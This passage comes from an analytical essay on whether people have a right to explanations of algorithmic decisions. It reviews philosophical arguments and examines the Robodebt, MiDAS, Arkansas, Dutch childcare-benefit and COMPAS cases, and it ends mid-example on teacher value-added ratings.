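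The alternatives to explanation have gaps too. Applicants who don't know that missed payments count have little reason to check their records for one. Buijsman adds that a person may accept all the facts but object to how the decision-maker reasoned from them, and that data and accuracy figures are not enough to support that objection.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Whether they are rare is an empirical question. Even if they are, a right may still be justified. Most people never need to appeal a court judgment, yet societies let everyone appeal because nobody knows in advance who will need to. But this defence works only if giving everyone the protection is not too burdensome.

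Requiring explanations could make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, point out that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and the person can check it independently. They argue that this requirement conflicts with accuracy whenever decision-makers, human or AI, have to discover the right criteria as they go. Suppose a museum wants a director who will take it in a new direction. If it has to give all rejected candidates a reason they can check, the panel is likely to count degrees and years of experience and ignore what it noticed in conversation. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a detailed one in particular cases.

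The museum is a favourable case for the objection. In a welfare office, the law sets out who is entitled to a benefit, so an official who cannot relate a decision to those criteria has probably not decided accurately. A lender falls in between, because it knows it wants repayment but has to discover what predicts it. So the objection weakens Vredenburgh's argument most for hiring, where she already accepts less.

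### Planning a life

Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opacity is a problem even when a system has no other faults. He imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that uses a questionnaire to screen every applicant for a government job. No team of people and no other algorithm picks better candidates. GOV-1 is free of problematic bias, rejected applicants can have a different system reconsider them, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants to work for the government therefore cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or spend a year abroad, or whether it was a mistake to give up a post in the student union for an extra mathematics course.

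Vaassen calls a system opaque to people to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its outcomes. Knowing the causes of an outcome means knowing which changes would alter it, so people facing an opaque system lack some knowledge of how to influence it. When a decision could change their lives, this makes it harder for them to exercise autonomy, by which Vaassen means shaping their lives according to their own goals. Opacity therefore matters morally because autonomy does.

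This argument requires explainability in the sense of reliable links between inputs and outputs, which people need to know before they apply. Knowing the system's inner workings would not help them. Vaassen gives the example of a rejected applicant who learns that the application activated one numbered node in a network and inhibited another. That could be a true causal explanation, but the applicant could do nothing with it.

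The student lacks information and may also be worse off for it, because she might otherwise have prepared differently and got the job. So the example excludes wrong decisions, but not all bad effects on people's lives. Someone who would have made the same choices anyway has lost much less, though she also chose without knowing what was at stake.

Advice on how to get a different result can itself threaten a person's autonomy. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that the decision-maker has to choose which factors to mention, and so has to judge what is best for the affected person. They call this "paternalism in the name of autonomy". To judge this well, the decision-maker has to find out more about the person's life.

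In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child-protection algorithm that tells parents what they must do to keep their child. The advice might be to arrive on time for appointments, but it might also be to give up alcohol or move house. Parents could hardly refuse, and they could not question how the change was connected to the child's safety. The explanation would help them get the result they want, but it would also increase the state's power over them. Pamuk also objects that such advice tells people how to meet the algorithm's terms without giving them a way to challenge those terms.

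These objections apply to explanations that offer recourse, and mostly to those that offer only one or two options. Pamuk allows that a complete set of options might not be a problem, though current methods usually produce only a few. Vaassen also wants people to have a range of realistic options, but he leaves open how to present them all in a form that people could use.

### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, focus mainly on businesses, which normally ask people to accept their terms before processing their data. They analyse consent as a relation with four parts: the person, the company, the processing of the person's data, and the explanation the company gives beforehand. The person consents to the processing under that explanation.

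For consent to count, a person has to choose voluntarily and competently and be reasonably well informed. But a machine-learning system can adapt to new data in ways the company did not foresee, and the company may put old data to new uses, so what the person agrees to is never complete at the time. Kim and Routledge conclude that consent has to include an assurance of trust. By asking for consent, the company invites the person to rely on it in matters neither can predict, much as someone making a promise does. They add the premise that readiness to explain afterwards gives this assurance in a way nothing else can, so a company that wants valid consent owes explanations later.

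Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. People harmed or wronged by a decision may demand a *remedial explanation* of what happened and why. Even people who have suffered no harm may demand an *updating explanation*. Their example is a student who has used a job-search site for a year and then reads that algorithms can discriminate. She wants to know what the site has done with her data since she signed up, so she can decide whether to keep trusting it. Both rights cover how the system works in general and how it treated the particular person, which goes further than Vredenburgh's rules and reasons.

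The remedial right depends on a bad outcome or some other wrong, but the updating right does not. Even so, the argument does not cover many of the people in the hardest cases. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where a decision-maker can properly act without consent. Rotterdam did not need welfare recipients' consent to score them, and a court does not ask defendants for permission to assess their risk.

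The premise that only explanations can give customers reason to trust a company is also doubtful. The company could instead submit to independent audits, promise compensation or let customers withdraw their data, and Karlan and Kugelberg's point about better means applies here too. In defence of the premise, an audit may show that a company treats most people well without answering the student's question about her own data. Still, explanations may be just one good assurance among several, and the argument requires them to be the only one.

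### Power that the public can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that decision-makers owe explanations to the whole political community. On his account, an organisation governs people when it sets, carries out and enforces an institution's norms. Welfare agencies do this, as do companies that decide what people may post online. When they govern with computational systems, they gain power over more people and more of their choices. Even when those who hold this power have good aims, it is in tension with individual liberty, people's standing as equals and collective self-determination. It is therefore permissible only if they use it legitimately and have the proper authority. Under Lazar's publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether these conditions hold, which they cannot do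 unless the powerful explain their decisions.

Jocelyn Maclure, whom Pamuk cites, argues from public reason, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Public reason requires those who exercise public power to justify it with reasons that citizens of different outlooks could all find reasonable. An official who can only report that the model gave a high score has not given such a reason.

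In these arguments, opacity is wrong because it prevents the public from checking how others use power over it. For example, Pamuk describes a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to review foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. News reports counted 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. The department gave the students no evidence and did not explain how it used the tool. Even if every revocation had followed the policy, the public could not have known that. The department's secrecy was enough to cause this problem, however simple the tool was.

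According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar thinks the community needs to see the decision rules, evidence that the training data were suitable and the process is robust, and signs that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons. An agency could publish all of this without telling a student anything about the decision on her own visa. Lazar regards individual rights as a separate matter that his argument complements.

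Karlan and Kugelberg also reject a right based on public reason. They say its supporters have no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable uses of science in policy. For instance, few citizens could follow the flood model behind a ban on building near a river, but most would not call the ban illegitimate for that reason. This is a good objection to anyone who wants the public to see inside every model. It does not count against asking for a public justification, because a government also owes people an explanation of what the building ban is for, why officials trust the model and who is responsible if they are wrong.

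Pamuk proposes something similar for algorithms, a *system-level justification* that defends how a system distributes benefits and burdens in terms ordinary people can understand. She prefers this to technical transparency, which she thinks mainly gives power to experts from private companies. A government could justify even a very complex model this way, although it would be harder to show that the model was right for the right reasons.

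### The decision or the system

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that calls for explicable AI wrongly focus on the system making a decision rather than on the decision itself. A decision needs an explanation because of the harm it could do, whether a person or a machine makes it. A film recommendation from an opaque program needs no explanation, but a decision to refuse someone a loan does, even if a person made it.

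An explanation helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that if we know that, we could write them down as ordinary rules and would not need machine learning. This doesn't seem to follow, because a lender may know that gender is an unacceptable consideration without being able to list all the acceptable ones, let alone say how much weight each should have.

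His main point fits most of the arguments above, since Vredenburgh, Vaassen and Lazar are all concerned with what people do to each other through institutions. Buijsman turns it into design advice. He describes a health insurer whose AI automatically pays claims it scores highly. An employee judges the other claims without the AI's help, so a person can explain every refusal, although nobody can explain the scores. Similarly, a hospital tool can suggest which tests to run for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors can then explain the diagnosis from the results. Buijsman thinks such arrangements satisfy both the outcome-based and the procedural arguments.

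Explanations are adequate only if they cover every decision that affects a person, including those made before the final one. In Rotterdam, the city could have said that a consultant was able to explain each final decision about benefits. But a model helped choose whom to investigate, and the investigation was itself a burden. Pepita Ceelie, who was investigated, needed an explanation of why she had been selected.

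### Are human decision-makers any easier to understand?

Human decisions can be opaque too. Vaassen reports that Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people rely on judges and committees without a deeper understanding of how their brains work. A hiring committee explains its decision by saying that one candidate's references were unconvincing and another lacked experience. If that is good enough for a committee, it seems unfair to demand much more from an algorithm.

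People may also sincerely give a reason that played no part in what they did, which psychologists call confabulation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected them. In a more serious example from Vaassen, a committee with an unconscious racial bias may regularly mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names, although no member believes that the names matter.

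Vaassen and Vredenburgh can accept all this, because their arguments also apply to people. The student would be no better off if a secretive committee replaced GOV-1, and Josef K.'s trial involved no algorithm. The objection is stronger against people who would regulate algorithms but leave the rules for officials unchanged.

Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, on which automated systems should be more transparent than human beings have to be. One reason to favour this standard is scale. Lazar points out that an individual once had to go through legislatures or courts to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions, whereas the head of the company that makes COMPAS can now do so by telling engineers to adopt a different measure of fairness. A bias in widely used software can affect defendants in dozens of places, not only those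 who come before one judge.

An applicant whom one loan officer turns down may succeed with another, but if all lenders used the same model, it would refuse her everywhere. Vredenburgh similarly says that detailed personal explanations matter less in a society where banks have to use several scoring models. But a model's consistency also makes it easier to examine. Lighthouse Reports could rerun Rotterdam's model on altered data, which nobody can do with a caseworker. This is a reason to let outsiders test a model even if nobody can follow how it works.

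Human decision-makers can also answer questions about their decisions. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* compares public officials to solicitors. Clients often take legal advice without hearing all the reasoning behind it, but a solicitor is prepared to justify it if asked, and works under professional rules. Pamuk worries that automation removes the personal contact through which people can argue their case. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that we can often explain human decisions without relying on what the decision-maker tells us, because we know the habits and social norms that people follow. We know much less about what to expect from a neural network.

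The stockings experiment suggests that an honest official may give a false answer, which limits what questioning can achieve. But an answer is useful even when it does not reveal the cause. Once a welfare office says it stopped a benefit because of undeclared income, the recipient can produce her bank statements, and a court can ask whether the office treated others the same way. The office can commit to a reason like this whether an official or a model made the first assessment. So the ability to question a decision depends more on the institution than on the workings of the brain or the software. Scale is the better argument for holding software to a stricter standard, and it applies equally to a simple scorecard that many institutions share.

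### If the system never made a mistake

Vaassen's thought experiment suggests testing the other arguments by imagining a system that makes no mistakes and treats nobody unfairly. His own objection would remain. So would Lazar's and Maclure's, because good results do not show the public that those in charge are entitled to their power. People would still have the interests Vredenburgh describes in planning around the rules and having a say in them, and customers could still ask Kim and Routledge's imaginary company for an update.

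If the system never harmed or wronged anyone, remedial explanations would have no use and outcome-based arguments would fail completely. People's interest in correcting mistakes, which Vredenburgh describes, would be much weaker. It would not disappear, because people who cannot check a system don't know that it is faultless. They may hesitate to make long-term plans if they have no way to correct an error that might upset those plans.

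An unexplained decision can therefore wrong someone without being a bad decision. Whether everyone should have a right to an explanation depends partly on outcomes. Vredenburgh's own test for such a right is whether explanations protect people better than the alternatives, and with what drawbacks. Applying it requires knowing how often opacity leads to wrong decisions or keeps them from being corrected, how many of them an explanation would have caught, and how much accuracy decision-makers would give up to provide explanations.

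These moral arguments also cannot show that opacity caused a particular loss. A lender that correctly refuses a loan without giving a reason may wrong the applicant, but an explanation would not have got her the money. A welfare office that demands repayment of a nonexistent debt does a much greater wrong, and explaining exactly how it calculated the sum may not prevent that wrong.

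## What harmed people in the welfare and benefits scandals?

In the 2010s, welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used automated systems to pursue people for money that many of them did not owe. Arkansas used one to cut the care that disabled people received at home. Writers on AI often present these scandals as proof that opaque systems harm people. Inquiries and lawsuits have since revealed how the systems worked, so it is possible to check how much opacity contributed to the harm.

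### How averaging created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. It had done this for years, but officials used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, asking employers for pay records if necessary. *Data matching*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report, describes how the department later sent between 10,000 and 20,000 letters a week and left the checking to the people who received them.

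By law, a person's benefit depended on their earnings each fortnight, but employers only had to report a yearly total to the tax office. If someone did not enter fortnightly figures online, the system divided the total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

For an invented example, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight. A person can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. If she earns x dollars in a fortnight, and x is between 100 and 1,100, she should get

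500 − 0.5 × (x − 100),

and above $1,100 she gets nothing. A casual worker has shifts for three fortnights and claims no benefit. Then the shifts stop, and she claims the full $500 for the next three. Her employer reports that she earned $3,600 over the whole period, an average of $600 a fortnight.

| Fortnight | Actual pay | Benefit paid | Averaged pay | Benefit due on averaged pay | Supposed overpayment |
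|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | no claim | $600 | no claim | none |
| 2 | $1,300 | no claim | $600 | no claim | none |
| 3 | $1,100 | no claim | $600 | no claim | none |
| 4 | $0 | $500 | $600 | $250 | $250 |
| 5 | $0 | $500 | $600 | $250 | $250 |
| 6 | $0 | $500 | $600 | $250 | $250 |

She owes nothing, but the formula gives her a debt of $750, or $825 with the 10 percent penalty that the department added to many debts.

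All the data in this calculation are correct. She did earn $3,600, and she would confirm that total if asked online. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Ombudsman, describes a similar complaint from Mr S, a casual security guard. Mr S said that he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed his yearly income online, and the next day he got a debt letter for A$3,777.43. He had no payslips, and his former employer had gone out of business. The department reduced the debt to zero after he asked for a reassessment and provided more details of his income.

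Averaging can also err in a person's favour. Someone who receives the invented benefit for two fortnights, and earns $400 in one and nothing in the other, should lose $150 of it in total. If her pay is averaged to $200 a fortnight, she loses only $100. Glenn noted that averaging helped some people, but the department had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

The formula gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but hardly any recipients did. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. He reported in an Austaxpolicy article that, among people with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with between about 5 and 10 percent of those on other benefits.

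In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, and nobody knows how many owed nothing. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the latest settlement covers people who became mentally ill after such a death.

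### What Australian officials kept hidden

In late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted by Tasmanian Times in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. One official had intentionally misled the department while it was preparing the proposal, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (March 2026).

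Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, knew it involved averaging. The Royal Commission found that he should have asked why his department no longer thought it needed new legislation. Other ministers could not have learned about averaging from the proposal. If they had known, they would have faced a retrospective change to the law, which the Commission thinks would have met opposition in parliament and among the public. Secrecy therefore probably helped produce the wrong debts, although what officials hid was a legal warning and some simple arithmetic.

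Failing to tell recipients how the system worked led to more wrong debts. The first letters asked people to confirm their income without explaining that the department might average it. Ms D, another of Glenn's complainants, had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter fortnightly figures. She accepted the tax office's total and got a debt of A$2,203.24, which the department cut to A$332.21 after an employee went through her payslips. A clear explanation at the start could have spared her most of that debt. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of everyone who had gone through its online system. It isn't known how many of them could have supplied better figures.

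Ms H, by contrast, understood the mistake in her debt but could not get the records to prove it. She had left a job in November 2010 and told Centrelink so when she claimed a benefit, but the system spread her pay from that job over the whole financial year. She explained this to the department. The business had changed hands several times and she could not get payslips from it, and an official told her that contacting the employer was her responsibility. The department had legal powers to demand the records but had stopped using them for these cases. Her debt of A$5,874.53 eventually fell to zero, but explaining the formula to her would not have cleared it any sooner, because she needed evidence or an agency that would find it.

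By January 2017 the press had published many accounts of wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had explained the fault to the minister in writing. Vredenburgh credits this publicity with letting people correct their debts, and it did help those who had the records. But the government continued the scheme for almost three more years, so public knowledge of the formula was not enough to stop it.

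Officials were still hiding the legal problem. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In 2017 an official misled the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Ombudsman's report then accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, and ministers quoted it against their critics. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice stated that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had the advice finalised.

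The scheme ended because two recipients went to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. This corrected her debt but left the averaging rule in place for other recipients. The second case, brought by Deanna Amato, led the government to concede in November 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt. Amato had noticed the error herself. The department had spread her wages over the whole financial year, although she had worked full-time for half of it and studied for the other half.

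Secrecy also affected compensation. The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and in June 2026 Beach approved up to A$475 million more in compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. Many will receive a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750, while those who can prove greater losses can ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028.

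### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which also ran on fixed rules, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported, and spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with yearly pay. When the figures differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that included a question about whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not reply within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud, often without any employee looking at the case.

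Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits, a penalty of four times that amount, and 12 percent interest. Someone with $1,000 in disputed benefits was billed $5,000 before interest. The agency collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds, and some people went bankrupt.

Claimants' lawyers and reporters exposed the problem through individual appeals. The state's auditor general criticised the system in 2016, and a federal lawsuit pushed the agency to review its findings. In the first 22,427 fully automated cases it checked, 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent in cases where an employee had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but an employee's involvement did not make the process reliable. About 40,000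 people were falsely accused.

The main fault was the rule that treated a failure to respond as proof of fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a missed message is hardly evidence of that. Opacity contributed because many people did not know they had been asked anything. Those who did find out often got a notice that did not say what they were accused of, which made it hard to appeal. Even if the agency had published all of the software's code, it would still have recorded someone who never opened the questionnaire as a fraudster. But a public rule might have alarmed a judge or a legislator earlier.

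The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### Care hours in Arkansas

In Arkansas, opacity caused more of the harm. The state pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to recommend a number of hours of care. The state then began to use a formula that researchers had developed to sort people by how much care they need. The nurse now filled in a long questionnaire, and software used some of the answers to assign the person to a group with a fixed number of hours. The researchers had used statistics to design the groups, but the finished system was a list of if-then rules and did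 not learn.

*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. When she asked the nurse why, the nurse could only refer to the computer. Some people gained hours under the algorithm, but others who lost them went without food or help with the toilet, or lay in soiled bedding until the next carer came.

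Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued on behalf of people whose hours had fallen, which forced the state and its contractors to explain the calculation. The software turned out to mishandle cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people, and a contractor had installed a version that left out problems caused by diabetes. De Liban also found faulty answers in the questionnaires. One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems, because their foot had been amputated.

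Until the lawsuit, the affected people could not detect these errors and the officials apparently had not. An engineer with access to the code and a few test cases could have found the missing conditions in an afternoon, so of the four cases, this one most clearly shows opacity hiding a wrong decision. The opacity also blocked correction, since nobody can argue against "the computer" at a hearing. But correcting the software would not have restored everyone's hours. The state had made a policy choice about how much care each group of disabled people needed, and the software applied it accurately, so a person in the right group could still get too little.

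Arkansas's Supreme Court upheld an order against the state in 2017 because officials had not given the public proper notice of the new formula. A judge barred the state from using the formula in 2018, and the state moved to a different assessment in 2019. The lawsuit did not seek damages, so winning it did not compensate people for the care they had already gone without.

### Suspicion and repayment in the Netherlands

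The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the only one of the four that involved a learned model, and writers on AI often cite it. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) write in *Reclaiming transparency* that the tax authority's reliance on a "learning algorithm" led to discrimination by the state. They say that the algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and that families then faced bankruptcy, lasting damage to their mental health, and the placement of thousands of children in foster care. Parents who tried to challenge decisions were told that officials had no access to the algorithm's inputs.

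The risk model was only one part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used it to score applications for childcare benefit by risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. These officials saw the high score but not the reasons for it. Officials also chose people without using the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of more than 200 families at once because they all used a childminding agency that the team suspected of fraud.

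The size of the repayment demands ruined parents. They had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share could lose the benefit for the whole year. Someone who had received €10,000 and had no receipt for the last €100 of her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. If the tax authority decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she also could not get a normal payment plan. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the 2020 report of the Dutch parliament's inquiry committee, criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the strict approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

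If the authority had kept the model but asked for repayment in proportion to the error, it would still have singled out foreigners, which is a serious wrong, but the parent with the missing receipt would have faced a small bill. If it had instead picked parents at random and kept the strict repayment rule, different families would have gone bankrupt. The model had some influence on who suffered, but the severity of the harm depended much more on the repayment rule.

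Opacity probably caused some of the wrongful suspicion, because an official who saw that nationality had raised a score might have questioned it. It did not cause the repayment rule, which lawyers and judges understood well. Before October 2019, a parent with a complete explanation of her risk score would still have lost in court if she could not find the receipt. But secrecy made the wrongs much harder to correct. Parents who asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages. In 2017 a senior lawyer at the tax authority advised in a memo that it had treated parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but the memo did not become public until 2020.

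The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still assessing claims for greater losses.

### Were these systems black boxes?

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas formula were not black boxes in the sense of models too complex for experts to follow. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer, who says Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". A rule requiring agencies to use transparent models would have allowed Robodebt. Even in the Netherlands, the model's complexity explains little about the repayments.

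The agencies in these cases could have explained their decisions in a paragraph. People who cite the scandals can fairly reply that the claimants faced opacity anyway. Ms D did not know that the department would average her pay, and Tammy Dobbs could not find out why she had lost 24 hours of care a week. It made no difference to them whether the reason was a neural network or simple arithmetic. But their complaint is about institutions that do not explain themselves, not about AI that is hard to explain.

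An explanation alone would not have been enough for everyone. Mr S and Ms H needed old pay records, and Dutch parents needed receipts. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) treats this as a separate failure, in which a person knows the reason for a decision but cannot check or disprove it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended plain-language explanations of automated decisions, but also a clear path to review, business rules that independent experts can examine, and publication of important tribunal rulings.

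Simple arithmetic can also be opaque to the institution that uses it. Klapdor's *Miscalculation* describes a separate Australian practice called income apportionment, in which officials spread a person's pay across neighbouring benefit fortnights if they could not tell exactly when she had earned it. The law did not allow this either. The Department of Social Services estimates that the practice could affect 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people. It goes back to at least 1991, long before Robodebt, and the department has not been able to find out when or why it began.

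## What harm has come from secret scores in courts, work and credit?

The welfare agencies could usually have explained their own rules, but courts, schools and employers often buy scores from private companies, which may treat the calculation as a trade secret. An official who uses such a score may understand it no better than the person being scored.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

The best-known ruling on a secret score is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), from the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge take the shooting charges into account. The judge ordered a report on Loomis's background, which included a COMPAS assessment.

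COMPAS gives a defendant three scores from one to ten, for the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections staff decide on placement, supervision and treatment. The software takes information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and compares it with data on other offenders. A high score puts someone in a group that reoffends often, but it does not estimate that person's own chance of reoffending.

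Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge told him so at sentencing and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis got six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis could see his scores and the recorded answers to 21 questions, including one that listed 12 previous arrests, and he could dispute any answer that was wrong. But Northpointe would not disclose how it weighted the answers or turned them into scores. His expert witness testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

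Loomis and the state also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared men only with other men. Compared with measuring him against everyone, the first method would make a man look riskier and the second less risky, because men reoffend more often than women. Neither side could prove which method Northpointe used.

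This opacity came mainly from secrecy, not complexity. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave the general form of the violence score as a weighted sum:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

A defence lawyer who had the weights and the rules for measuring each item could have calculated the score on paper. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests performed as well as COMPAS.

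The court upheld the sentence without dissent. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community. Any report that includes the scores must warn judges that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that it may, according to some studies, rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

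Stewart writes that the Wisconsin court acknowledged COMPAS's opacity as "a significant problem". The phrase comes from Justice Abrahamson, who was describing the court's own lack of understanding. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over Abrahamson's objection. The company might still have withheld the weights, but the court had turned down some of the help available.

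The Loomis case shows that a court can use a score it doesn't understand, but not that anyone spent longer in prison as a result. Nobody has shown that the scores were wrong, and the sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. His statement is weak evidence, because he was defending his own decision and had originally listed the risk assessment among his reasons. But his other reasons were substantial, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

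Disclosing the weights would have let Loomis test his scores, but it would not have prevented a judge from using the tool for the wrong purpose. The judge needed no secret information to notice that problem, because the report included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer also said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing.

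### A wrong answer in a parole file

In 2016, a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a New York Times opinion article against trade secrets in criminal justice, attributes the decision to his high COMPAS score. Rodríguez discovered that one of the inputs to his assessment was wrong. Because he did not know its weight, he could not explain how the error had affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it.

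The error might have been decisive, like the false missed payment in the loan example, or it might have made almost no difference. Neither Rodríguez nor the board had any way to tell.

He still had the faulty score when he returned to the board in 2017, but he got parole and left prison in mid-May. So the score did not make parole impossible. The article suggests only that he might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to contest the system's logic.

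Opacity probably helped to block the correction of the wrong input, though it didn't cause the error. But the prison could have corrected the false answer and run the software again without knowing the weights. A right to that correction and a new score would have helped Rodríguez at least as much as a copy of the formula, and Northpointe could have kept the formula secret.

Where a defendant needs to examine the software, the article recommends a protective order, which lets the defence see a trade secret but forbids it to pass it on. Billy Ray Johnson, whom a California court sentenced to life without parole, offered to accept such an order so that his expert could review TrueAllele, which prosecutors had used to analyse DNA from the crime scenes. The court still refused to order disclosure of the program's code.

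New York's board was free to release Rodríguez despite his score, but a newer Louisiana law removes that discretion from the parole board in thousands of cases. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a "moderate risk"* (2025) describes Calvin Alexander, who had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record before his hearing. His "moderate risk" score made him ineligible for parole. A full explanation of the score would not have helped him unless the score contained a mistake, because the law made the score final.

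### Ratings that teachers could not recompute

A federal judge in Texas was less tolerant of a secret score than the Wisconsin court had been. Courthouse News reported that Houston's school district licensed EVAAS, a teacher rating system, from the software company SAS Institute in 2011. EVAAS is a value-added model, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to students' test results. It predicts students' results from their earlier ones and attributes the difference between the predicted and actual results to the teacher. The district used the ratings to help decide which teachers to dismiss.

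A teacher could not calculate her own rating from her students' results alone, because the rating also depended on everyone else's. As a much simpler example, suppose a district has three teachers and rates each by how far her class's gain in test points is above or below the average for the three classes. A clerk enters the third class's gain as 8 instead of 5.

| Teacher | True gain | Recorded gain | Rating with the error | Corrected rating |
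|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 0 | +1 |
| Third | 5 | 8 | +2 | 0 |

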